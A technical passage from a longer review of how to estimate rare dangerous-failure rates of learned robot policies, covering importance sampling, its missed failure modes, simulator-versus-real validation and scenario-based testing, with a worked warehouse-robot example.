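For the warehouse robot, x would include the positions and masses of the boxes, the friction of the floor and the gripper, the lighting, the paths of the people nearby and the sensor noise. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, x also includes its random numbers. The tester can draw those numbers from their usual distribution, and then they don't affect the weights.

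The tester also needs to know p(x) for every variable whose distribution the proposal changes. That is easy for box positions but hard for human motion. With a library of recorded motions, the tester can sample the dangerous ones more often, but can't test motions outside the library. With a generative model of motion, the tester can apply importance sampling to the model's random inputs, because their distribution is known.

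In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) reweight only the scenarios, so their method works even when nobody can compute the policy's action probabilities. They choose scenarios from 10,000 patches of terrain for a walking robot and from 1,331 force vectors for a robot arm.

When perturbations can change at every control step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A one-minute episode with 20 steps a second has 1,200 such factors. If the factors are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10%, the average squared weight is 1.01¹²⁰⁰, or about 150,000. A million weighted runs then estimate a typical average about as precisely as seven unweighted runs. A good proposal distribution can avoid this because only the weights of failed runs enter the estimate, but it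 has to concentrate its changes on the few moments that affect whether the run fails.

Camera images make the search harder. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and changing them freely would mostly produce pictures that no camera would take. Testers therefore vary the scene and let the simulator render the image. This keeps the number of variables manageable, but a network's mistakes may depend on details such as a reflection or the texture of a jacket, and may change abruptly from one image to the next. A proposal distribution with a few smooth peaks fits such a failure region badly.

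### Undetected failure modes

Suppose the worker in the toy example can be hurt by drifting in either direction. A drift of more than 4.89 standard deviations towards the robot ends in contact with the arm, and an equally large drift the other way ends in contact with a swinging load. Each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the total is 10⁻⁶. If the proposal is concentrated on the arm side, 1,000 runs give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a reported standard error of about 7%, which puts the true value more than 13 standard errors away.

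In theory, the estimate is still right on average, because about one run in 10²² would land on the side with the load and have a weight of several quadrillion. No tester will ever see such a run, so adding runs from the same proposal shrinks the reported error but leaves the estimate at half the true rate.

In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated an F-16 fighter whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive while its roll and pitch sensors drift. Each run has 202 random variables, and the aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. The true failure probability was 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, high enough to check with plain simulation. When they fitted proposals made of several normal distributions, a common choice, the only failures these produced were stalls. With the cross-entropy method,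 the estimates averaged 99.9% too low over 50 repeats, with almost no spread.

The missed collisions may not explain the whole error, because the same kind of proposal was about as far off on artificial test problems with 40 to 200 variables. The team's own method describes each cluster of failures by eight directions of variation instead of all 202. It produced both stalls and collisions, but its estimates were still 49% too low on average after 69,000 runs. Plain simulation with the same number of runs would have produced about 42 failures and a standard error of 15%.

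Adding components to the proposal doesn't reliably help. On a test function with three failure regions, Gao and Karniadakis found that the 2019 version of the cross-entropy method missed the third. Its average estimate was off by 24% with three components, although repeated runs varied by only 7%, and by 31% with six components. Their heavy-tailed version reduced the error to 8%.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) adapts several proposals in parallel and lets each contribute to the next level of a subset simulation. On a function with four failure regions, this method found all four, while a competing method found two. The paper also shows that a single proposal can perform very badly as variables are added. In an 80-dimensional test with a failure probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, an older method combining subset simulation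 and importance sampling estimated 5.6 × 10⁻¹², about 40 million times too low.

The errors were visible because these tests had known answers. For a robot policy with a true failure rate near 10⁻⁶, a tester would see only a stable estimate, with no known answer to check it against. Restarting the search from different conditions and adding wide proposals make a missed failure mode less likely, but neither gives the probability that a missed mode remains.

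### Finite-sample guarantees

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, offer an upper bound that remains valid even if the proposal misses failures. It is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound, which means that it holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. A share α of the runs comes from a distribution aimed at suspected failures, and the rest comes from the nominal distribution. No weight can then exceed

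W = 1 ÷ (1 − α).

If P̂ is the weighted estimate and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, then with confidence 1 − β,

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1)).

The bound requires independent runs, a proposal fixed before the runs begin, and probability densities that the tester can compute. It also requires a reliable way to tell whether each run failed.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a model of a small drone that must stay within a band of heights. They put 15% of a million runs into the suspected failure region, which did not contain all the failures. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. At 99.9999% confidence, the method gave a bound of 0.0138, and plain simulation gave 0.0143. They also tested a car that must brake behind another, where the true probability was about 0.0085. The method's bound again approached the true value faster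 than the bound from plain simulation.

The advantage disappears at 10⁻⁶ because the last term of the bound remains even if no run fails. At 95% confidence, that term is about 8.6 × W/N. With α at 15%, as in the drone test, reducing it to 10⁻⁶ takes 10.1 million runs, compared with 3.0 million for an ordinary zero-failure test.

A sharper inequality could reduce the 10.1 million runs, but not below 3.0 million without further assumptions. Suppose all possible conditions are divided into a million regions that are equally likely in use. The probabilities that a proposal assigns to these regions sum to 1, so at least one region has a probability of no more than one in a million. If all the failures lie in that region, the tester needs at least 3.0 million independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Large reductions in the number of runs therefore depend on knowing something about where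 the failures are. In the toy example, the tester knew that contact happens only beyond 4.75.

Some of that knowledge can be proved. An arm that reaches 1.2 metres can't touch someone five metres away, so the tester can exclude such runs without simulating them. Suppose every possible failure lies in a set that covers 1% of encounters. An overall failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is then 10⁻⁴ within the set, and a zero-failure test takes 30,000 runs. The tester can also count the whole set as failures, which gives an upper bound without any further runs, but here that bound would be 1%, too high to be useful. Both bounds are certifiable only if the set contains every possible failure. Geometry can establish that for reach and speed. Nobody has a comparable proof for the images that a network misreads, and a boundary that another network has learned from examples doesn't provide one.

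### Experiments on simulated machines

*Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple mobile robot among its test systems. The team trained a normalizing flow, a network that converts simulated outcomes into points from a standard normal distribution and back. They then searched for failures among those points, where the failure regions are easier to cover. They drew an ellipsoid around example failures and counted every sampled point inside it as a failure.

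The table compares this sampler with the methods described above. The last column gives the standard error that plain simulation would have with the same number of simulator runs. For the flow-based sampler, the count includes only the runs used to train the flow, because the later search draws points from the flow without running the simulator.

| System and method | Failure probability | Simulator runs | Estimate | Plain simulation |
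|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction, heavy-tailed cross-entropy | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3,300 | 0.6% off, spread 3.5% | about 2,500% |
| Function with four failure regions, several proposals | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 8,000 | typical error 4.5% | 140% |
| Oscillator with 200 variables, low-rank proposals | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 0.4% too high, spread 3.1% | 19% |
| F-16 with sensor drift, low-rank proposals | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69,000 | 49% too low, spread 62% | 15% |
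| Mobile robot, flow | 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 48% too high, spread 7.5% | 3.7% |
| Racing car, flow | 6.2 × 10⁻³ | 500,000 | 4.0% too low, spread 1.1% | 1.8% |
| F-16 with varied starting state, flow | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 61.5% too low, spread 0.1% | 1.5% |

The savings are large for the heat problem and the artificial functions. For the aircraft, the car and the mobile robot, counting failures in the same number of plain runs would have been more accurate. This comparison somewhat understates the flow's value, because a tester can reuse it when the definition of failure changes. Its ellipsoids were also meant to err toward overestimating the failure rate. They did so for the mobile robot, but the F-16 estimate was still far too low.

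Plain simulation does well in these rows because the failures are common, and it would lose that advantage at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. But checking a rare-event estimate to within 10% at that probability would take 100 million plain runs. The evidence on moving machines therefore comes from cases where failures are hundreds or thousands of times more likely than the ones that matter here, and even in those cases the estimates were sometimes badly wrong.

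Researchers on self-driving cars took up these methods earlier than those working on robot arms. Dietrich and colleagues cite a 2018 study by O'Kelly and colleagues that used rare-event simulation to test a complete driving system. Starting in 2021, Feng and colleagues worked on simulated traffic with more frequent dangerous encounters. The phrase "curse of rarity", which He and colleagues take from that research, means that as a policy improves, its remaining failures show up less and less often in ordinary runs.

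Few studies apply rare-event estimation to manipulators or mobile robots with learned policies. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) recommends importance sampling to estimate a learned policy's risk before it moves from simulation to a real machine. He and colleagues use importance sampling mainly for training. They train a small network to predict which scenarios will make the policy fail at its task, then collect more data from those scenarios. They use the network's score only to rank scenarios, not as a probability. None of these studies estimates how often a learned policy would injure someone.

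### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Much simulation testing aims instead to find failures so that developers can fix them. Engineers call this falsification. An optimiser or a second learned policy changes the conditions until the robot fails. According to Dietrich and colleagues, such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure region.

A successful search shows that the policy can fail, but not how often it will. If 400 of 1,000 searched runs end with the arm hitting someone, the policy's failure probability in use could be 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹², because the 40% depends on which conditions the search picked. To turn those runs into an estimate, the tester would have to know how likely the search was to pick each condition, and most optimisers don't provide that probability. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests two simulated robots on picking up and placing objects, concentrates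 its runs near the boundary between success and failure and fits a statistical model to the outcomes. Its purpose is to map dangerous combinations of conditions, and the authors warn that the model misses more complicated interactions between them.

A search can still improve an estimate. The tester can place a component of the proposal distribution on each failure the search finds, then draw a fresh batch from the finished proposal and weight the results. The tester needs a fresh batch because the runs used to build the proposal were selected for failing. If the search later finds a kind of failure that the proposal almost never produces, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the tester has to add a component and run a new batch.

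A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because a million optimiser runs may all be variations of the same harmless encounter. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply to them. A separate test that samples runs from the nominal distribution and sees no failures would still give a valid bound on the simulated failure probability, even if the search missed some failures.

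## From a simulated failure rate to a real one

Rare-event methods estimate how often a robot would fail if the warehouse were exactly like the simulator. Let p_sim be that rate, p̂_sim the tester's estimate of it, and p_real the rate in the actual warehouse. The total error is then

p̂_sim − p_real = (p̂_sim − p_sim) + (p_sim − p_real).

Adding simulation runs shrinks the sampling error, p̂_sim − p_sim, but does not change the model error, p_sim − p_real.

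### Sources of model error

Contact physics can produce a very large model error. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated can in a basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present. The can shot out in 91% of positions in the physics engine PhysX, with the settings of a robot benchmark, and in 5% in another engine, MuJoCo, at its default settings. Each figure has a standard error below two percentage points, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the engines treat contact.

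The team traced the problem to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. The engine reported an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall when they weren't touching, then removed the overlap in one step, which threw the can out. On five tasks that involve placing objects in containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an event. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

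These false contacts mostly made the policy look worse than it was. Errors that make a policy look better than it is matter more for safety. In another benchmark, the team found objects that stuck to an open gripper, and a simulator with that fault would miss some dropped loads.

Simulated sensing also adds errors, because rendered images differ from camera images and a network may react to the difference. People are harder to model than cameras. The comparisons below use tasks with objects, so they give no evidence on whether simulated workers move like real ones. Even if the physics is perfect, a wrong assumption about the distribution of conditions biases a simulated failure rate, as it would a rate from physical tests.

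### Agreement between simulated and real scores

Researchers usually check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Several recent comparisons use physics simulators. *PolaRiS* (2025), *SimFoundry* (2026) and *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) reconstruct real scenes from video or photographs. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) uses a simulated copy of a table with a low-cost arm. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) covers several types of robot, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) takes its real results from public evaluations. Other comparisons, including *RoboWorld* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful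 Robot Demonstrations* (2026), use learned world models, which are networks trained to predict the results of a robot's commands, usually as video.

| Simulator | Comparison with real robots | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| *Genie Sim Benchmark* | 22 robot–task pairs | 0.97 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 752 real picking trials | 0.96 |
| *SimFoundry* | 5 policies, 7 tasks | 0.91 |
| *PolaRiS* | 4 policies, 6 scenes, 20 real trials of each policy per scene | 0.90 on average |
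| Hickok | 5 policies, 225 real trials | 0.90 |
| Verma and colleagues, measured objects | 10 task–policy pairs, 200 real trials | 0.90 |
| Verma and colleagues, default objects | the same 200 real trials | 0.51 |
| *RoboWorld* (learned) | 8 policies | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (learned) | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |
| *PlayWorld* (learned) | 20 real trials per policy | 0.88 |

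Most of these correlations are high enough to make simulation useful for choosing between policies, but they are much weaker evidence about absolute failure rates. A simulator that reproduced only a fifth of every policy's failures would still have a correlation of 1 with the real results.

Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies in the same order as the real arm, but its success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points too high. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by an average of 31 points.

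Simulators can underestimate real success as well as overestimate it. Hickok suggests reading simulated success as an upper bound on real success, which fits his own data, but simulated success in *DREAM* (2026) was 7 to 14 points below real success in every case but one. The learned model in *ViTacWorld* (2026) underestimated success by 9 points on average over 600 paired trials, and by 26 points in one case. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general tasks but 0.84 overall, because a policy trained only on real data struggled with precise tasks in the simulator.

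Some of these comparisons are imprecise because they use few trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 episodes for each version of a policy, and attributes part of the disagreement between simulated and real results to those small numbers. With 20 real trials and a success rate near 50%, the real rate alone has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

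Agreement also depends on how carefully the simulation is built. Verma and colleagues simulated the same robot station twice, changing only the objects and the background scene. One version used objects scaled with a calibration board and given individual masses and friction values. The other used sizes judged by eye and the engine's default physics, and its collision shapes filled in the hollow of a bowl. The average error was 7.0 points with the measured objects and 17.5 with the defaults. The difference in error was statistically clear, but ten task–policy pairs were too few to establish the difference in correlation. The authors' employer, whose software was used to build the better version, paid for the real trials, but an outside evaluator ran and graded them.

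Good agreement in one study also doesn't guarantee it in another. SIMPLER's developers reported a strong correlation between results from this earlier simulator and real results, but Hickok cites a later study with 1,115 real trials in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real robot's.

For safety, the simulator has to reproduce individual failures. Hickok's 225 pairs of real and simulated runs started from matching layouts. The real arm failed its task in 146 pairs, and in 57 of those (39%) the simulated arm succeeded. In another ten pairs, only the simulated arm failed. Two real runs would also sometimes disagree, since some policies choose actions partly at random. *SC3-Eval* (2026) notes that two learned evaluators can agree on the success rate yet disagree on which runs fail and why.

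A particular weakness of learned world models is that they can predict success when the robot would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's commands in successful demonstrations, for example to loosen its grip or release an object early. They executed the altered commands to confirm which ones failed, then had the models predict the outcomes. In simulated tests, a model with ordinary further training gave 80% of 484 confirmed failures a score that indicated success. In tests on a real arm, a model trained further on successes alone made the same kind of error in 27 of 30 cases.

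Training on confirmed failures reduced these shares to about 38% and 33%. In the simulated tests, however, the share of successful runs that the model scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. A developer who used either version to count dangerous failures would still miss many of them.

### Correction with paired trials

If the simulator's average error is unknown, a tester can estimate it on a small sample and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, does this with a statistical guarantee. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies it to robots under the name SureSim.

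The tester first draws n + N set-ups at random from the operating profile and simulates all of them. The tester then chooses n of these at random and also runs them on the real robot. Let fᵢ be the simulated score of set-up i and Yᵢ its real score, both between 0 and 1. The estimate of the real average is

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ), over the n paired set-ups, + (1/(n + N)) × Σ fᵢ, over all set-ups.

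SureSim corrects the average of the many simulated scores using the average difference between paired real and simulated scores. If the simulated scores are ten points too high, the correction lowers the estimate by ten points on average. SureSim then calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of trials, even if the simulator is inaccurate, although an inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider.

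The SureSim team tested two policies on a Franka arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing random noise. It had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The second, π₀, is a general-purpose robot model that the team had trained further to put seven kinds of object into a box. Scores gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

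For the diffusion policy, the team used 60 paired objects, tested both in simulation and on the robot, and 700 more tested only in simulation. Each object's real score was an average over five starting positions, so the 60 pairs took 300 robot runs. Simulated and real scores correlated at about 0.7. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 using the real scores alone. The team calculates this saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For π₀, with 60 pairs and a correlation of 0.59, SureSim saved over 20%.

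More simulation eventually stops helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of pairs. In large samples, simulation can save real trials only if the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores. For the diffusion policy, the variance was 0.054 for the differences and 0.104 for the real scores. By the usual large-sample formula, even unlimited simulation would therefore save only about half the real trials.

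SureSim did not reduce the number of real trials needed when π₀ was limited to its three easier starting positions. The robot's average score from those positions was 0.983, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. When nearly every trial succeeds, there is little variation for a simulator to predict, and the same is true when a robot's dangerous failures are rare.

The experiment also shows how a mismatch in conditions, which SureSim's guarantee doesn't cover, can affect the result. The additional simulated objects came from an existing library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models was available. In the π₀ test with a correlation of 0.59, the policy scored an average of 0.825 on the real objects, 0.820 on their simulated copies and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula gives about 0.778, nearly 0.05 too low for the real objects,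 probably because the library objects were harder.

### The limit on rare failures

The same correction can be written for dangerous failures. A real failure either has a matching failure in the paired simulation or does not, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + P(the real robot fails and the simulated one does not).

If n independent pairs contain no case in which only the real robot failed, the rule of three bounds that last probability at about 3.0/n with 95% confidence. The guaranteed bound on the real rate is therefore

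p_sim + 3.0/n.

With 1,000 pairs, the second term is 0.003 per episode. At 60 episodes an hour, that is 0.18 dangerous failures per hour, or 180,000 times the warehouse robot's target. The bound would remain at 0.18 per hour even if a billion more simulated episodes showed that p_sim is practically zero. If every pair put a person-sized dummy within reach of the arm, and such encounters occurred three times an hour in service, the bound would be 0.009 per hour, still 9,000 times the target.

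Meeting the target would take 180 million pairs even if the simulated robot never failed, and 360 million if the simulated failure rate were half the allowed rate. Each pair includes a real episode, so the tester would have to run at least as many episodes on hardware as the zero-failure test requires.

Simulation adds nothing to the guarantee if the real robot has no dangerous failures in the paired trials. The n real episodes alone give a bound of 3.0/n, and the paired formula adds p_sim to it. Simulation helps only if real failures occur and the simulator reproduces them. Suppose the robot fails in 30 of 1,000 real episodes, the simulator reproduces all 30, and many more simulated runs give a rate of 3.0%. The paired bound is then 3.3%, while the real trials alone give about 4%. Paired correction is therefore useful when failures are common, but a robot working near people should not have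 common dangerous failures.

No estimator can remove this limit without further assumptions. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes, in ways the simulator never reproduces, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 pairs without a failure. The data would then look the same as if the simulator were perfect and the robot were safe.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of robot agents that write their own code, recommends that reports state whether paired real trials exist and, if so, how many. A safety assessor needs that number to calculate the 3.0/n term.

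### Assumptions that could justify a lower bound

A tester who wants a lower bound has to assume something about how the simulator can be wrong. One option is to validate the simulator's components separately. For example, the tester can measure the robot's stopping distance hundreds of times in a day, at different speeds and loads, without waiting for anyone to step into its path. The tester can also use a force plate to check the simulated force of a collision.

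If 300 test stops all end within 60 cm, the rule of three still allows up to 1% of stops to be longer. To claim that only one stop in a million exceeds some distance, the tester needs a model of the rare long stops. If stopping distances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, one in a million exceeds 49.5 cm. A patch of oil on the floor would make that model wrong. The tester also has to assume that a system built from correct components is itself correct. One of those components is the learned policy's response to an unfamiliar image, which nobody can validate in this way.

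The tester can also bound the physical parameters, for example by establishing that the floor's friction coefficient is between 0.4 and 0.8, that no load exceeds 10 kg and that the sensor delay is at most 100 milliseconds. The highest simulated failure rate in those ranges is then an upper bound on the real rate, if the simulator's equations are right and the list of parameters is complete.

Completeness is hard to guarantee. Hickok attributes the low real success rates on bin tasks largely to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Fitting parameters to real robots helps but may leave much of the error. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, fitting reduced the average error over 14 comparisons from 5.5 to 4.4 points, although sampling error probably explains some of the remaining error.

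A tester can also bound the difference between the simulated and real distributions as a whole. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* searches for the distribution ρ that gives the worst performance while staying close to the simulated distribution q. Its limit on the discrepancy is

Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k,

summed over all states s. For a failure with simulated probability p, it follows that the worst case is

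p + √(k × p × (1 − p)).

Suppose the warehouse robot's simulated rate is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per episode, a tenth of the limit, and k is 0.01. Shifting a single normally distributed condition by a tenth of its standard deviation produces a discrepancy that large. The worst-case real rate is then 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per episode, about 245 times the limit. To meet the limit, k would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and no feasible number of real trials could establish that without further assumptions. The paper uses the method to rank walking policies for a humanoid robot, which is much less demanding.

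The tester could instead calibrate the simulator on milder events that happen often enough to count. Suppose the simulator predicts that the arm passes within 50 cm of someone ten times an hour, within 20 cm once in ten hours, and within 5 cm once in a thousand hours, and touches someone once in ten million hours. A hundred robots could collect 10,000 real hours in just over four days. If the simulator is right, they would record about 100,000 passes within 50 cm, 1,000 within 20 cm and ten within 5 cm. Close agreement on all three counts would be good evidence that the simulator predicts ordinary near misses accurately.

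The step from 5 cm to contact, a factor of 10,000, would still come entirely from the simulator. As in subset simulation, the tester has to assume that contacts are extreme versions of the same close passes. That assumption is false when the policy hits a worker it failed to recognise.

Calibration may not carry over between policies either. On the same 45 layouts in Hickok's study, policies had between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many real failures as simulated ones. A correction fitted to one policy could therefore be wrong by a factor of two for another, even for failures that occur in a large share of episodes. The developer would have to check the calibration again after retraining the policy.

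## Scenario-based testing and unlisted conditions

Scenario-based testing stages rare situations that could take years to occur in service. For example, a tester can use a dummy to stage a child stepping out from behind a warehouse pallet in a minute. The tester divides the robot's operation into classes of situation, estimates how often each occurs in service, tests the robot in each and combines the results.

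### Origins in automated driving

Much of the method comes from work on self-driving cars. In the late 2010s, the German project PEGASUS studied how safe an automated car has to be and how to verify that it is. Its example was a highway pilot, which drives the car on motorways, according to *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, a final report by Bosch, one of the partners. The project sorted recorded traffic into scenario classes, then tested cases from each class in simulation, on proving grounds and on real roads. A later project, VVM (2023), extended the method to city traffic. ISO published ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, in 2022, and ISO 34505, on evaluating scenarios and generating test cases, in 2025. BSI published the British edition of ISO 34505 as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025).

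*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a worker reaches into the workspace while the arm places a box". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a hand speed between 0.2 and 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, so a tester can run it.

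### Exposure and conditional failure probability

Let eᵢ be the exposure of class i, the number of times per hour that the robot meets it in service, and let qᵢ be the probability that one such encounter ends in a dangerous failure. The dangerous-failure rate is then

λ = Σ eᵢ × qᵢ, summed over all classes.

For cars, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies each term by crash severity. The warehouse robot's target counts all dangerous failures equally, so the severity factor is not needed here.

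Exposures are measured from recordings of operation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) tags activities in driving data, such as braking or changing lanes, then searches for the combination of tags that defines a scenario class and counts how often that combination occurs per hour. A warehouse operator could do the same with tags such as "person within reach" and "view blocked".

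The table gives a hypothetical catalogue for the warehouse robot, with about three encounters an hour in total.

| Class | Encounters per hour | Dangerous failures per encounter | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker walks past within reach | 2.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Worker reaches into the workspace | 0.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Robot lifts a slippery box next to someone | 0.08 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
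| Worker steps out from behind a pallet | 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Child steps out from behind a pallet | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total rate is 9 × 10⁻⁷, just below the target. A worker walking past is 25,000 times as common as a child stepping out, but the child scenario class contributes twice as much to the rate.

The classes must not overlap, or the sum will count some encounters twice. If a worker reaches in while the robot lifts a slippery box, a fixed rule has to assign the episode to one class. The exposures should also describe the surroundings rather than the policy. The catalogue therefore lists slippery boxes rather than slips, because how often a box slips depends on how the policy grips it.

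Robotics has done less of this groundwork than the car industry. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and notes that variable surroundings make it hard to derive unusual cases systematically. Its running example is a restaurant robot that must not crash into people or exceed 0.8 metres per second. A tester could use such requirements to derive scenario classes, such as a guest pushing back a chair in the robot's path, but would still have to find out how often each occurs.

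Some criteria set a separate limit for each class of scenario. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), for example, sets a maximum rate of harmful events for each functional scenario. Under such a rule, splitting one scenario into two doubles the total rate allowed for it, even though the system is no safer. Limiting the sum of the rates across all scenarios avoids this problem.

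### The zero-failure bound with several classes

Suppose the tester runs nᵢ independent trials in class i, with conditions in the same proportions as in service, and no trial in any class fails. The probability of this result is about e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). To find the 95% bound, the tester considers every set of failure probabilities that gives the result at least a 5% chance, which means

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ 3.0.

Among these sets, the failure rate is highest when all the failures belong to the class with the most exposure per trial. The bound is therefore

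λ ≤ 3.0 × the largest eᵢ/nᵢ.

To get a bound per episode, the tester replaces eᵢ with wᵢ, the share of episodes in class i. The bound is then 3.0 times the largest wᵢ/nᵢ.

With n trials in total, this bound can't be lower than the ordinary 3.0/n. If every class had the same failure probability p, the probability of n failure-free trials would be the usual (1 − p)ⁿ, however the trials were divided among the classes. The bound equals 3.0/n if the tester allocates trials in proportion to the shares wᵢ, and any other allocation raises it.

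For the warehouse robot, the bound reaches 10⁻⁶ per hour when each class has had 3.0 million × eᵢ trials:

| Class | Failure-free trials needed | Time on one test station, at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks past | 7.5 million | 14 years |
| Worker reaches in | 1.2 million | 2.3 years |
| Slippery box | 240,000 | 5.5 months |
| Worker behind a pallet | 60,000 | 6 weeks |
| Child behind a pallet | 300 | 5 hours |

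The total is nine million encounters, the same number the test needed without classes. If the tester instead ran 1.8 million trials of each class, the total would be the same, but the bound would be 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ because the most common class would have too few trials. Calculating a separate 95% bound for each class and adding them up is valid but wasteful. With the trials in the table, each class would contribute 10⁻⁶, and the sum would be five times the target.

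### Where scenario classes save trials

Neurohr and colleagues also argue, without the formula, that a sound case for leaving out some classes of operation reduces the total test effort, but dividing operation into classes doesn't. Suppose the operator fits a rail along the aisle and an engineer shows that neither the arm nor its load can reach across it. Workers who walk past are then out of danger, and the remaining classes need 1.5 million trials, which ten test stations could run in about three and a half months.

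*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates how much a partial proof reduces testing for software. With a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per run, a proof that covers 99% of runs reduces the number of test runs needed from three billion to 30 million, if the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs.

Staging rare encounters also shortens testing. In service, the robot would need 3.0 million hours to meet 300 children behind pallets, whereas a test station can stage 300 such encounters in five hours. Staging saves little time when testing encounters with workers who walk past, because these are common in service.

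The 300 trials have to vary as real encounters would. If a dummy always appears from behind the same pallet at the same speed, the trials repeat one concrete scenario 300 times. Testing one representative case per class assumes that small changes in conditions cause only small changes in behaviour, and Neurohr and colleagues warn against assuming this with machine learning. If a search algorithm picks the hardest cases, the results need importance weights before they can be used to estimate the failure rate.

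Uncertainty about exposure also adds trials, though not many for rare classes. If 10,000 hours of recordings contain one child behind a pallet, the 95% upper limit on the exposure is 4.7 per 10,000 hours, and the test grows from 300 trials to about 1,400. If an expert only imagines the encounter and the recordings contain none, the limit is 3.0 per 10,000 hours and the test takes 900 trials. The exposure limit and the failure bound can each be wrong 5% of the time, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

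### The share of episodes of unseen types

A catalogue may also leave out classes that nobody has imagined or recorded. Neurohr and colleagues say that experts can't guarantee completeness and that recordings help only if the relevant phenomena leave traces in them. Even a complete list can become outdated, such as when people change how they behave around the machines. As with any untested conditions, the bound can't fall below the unlisted share of episodes unless the assessor can limit the danger in those episodes.

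This share can be estimated from a log of episodes sorted into types. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the method goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The missing mass is the total probability of all types that the log doesn't contain, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is

f₁ ÷ n,

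where f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among n episodes.

This works because each episode in the log can be treated as a future one and compared with the rest. In a log of 10,000 episodes, an episode is new to the other 9,999 if its type occurs only once. If 40 episodes are of types seen once, about 0.4% of future episodes will be of unseen types. At 60 episodes an hour, the warehouse robot would meet one about every four hours. Even if all other episodes were harmless, at most one in 240,000 of these unseen-type episodes could be allowed to end in a dangerous failure.

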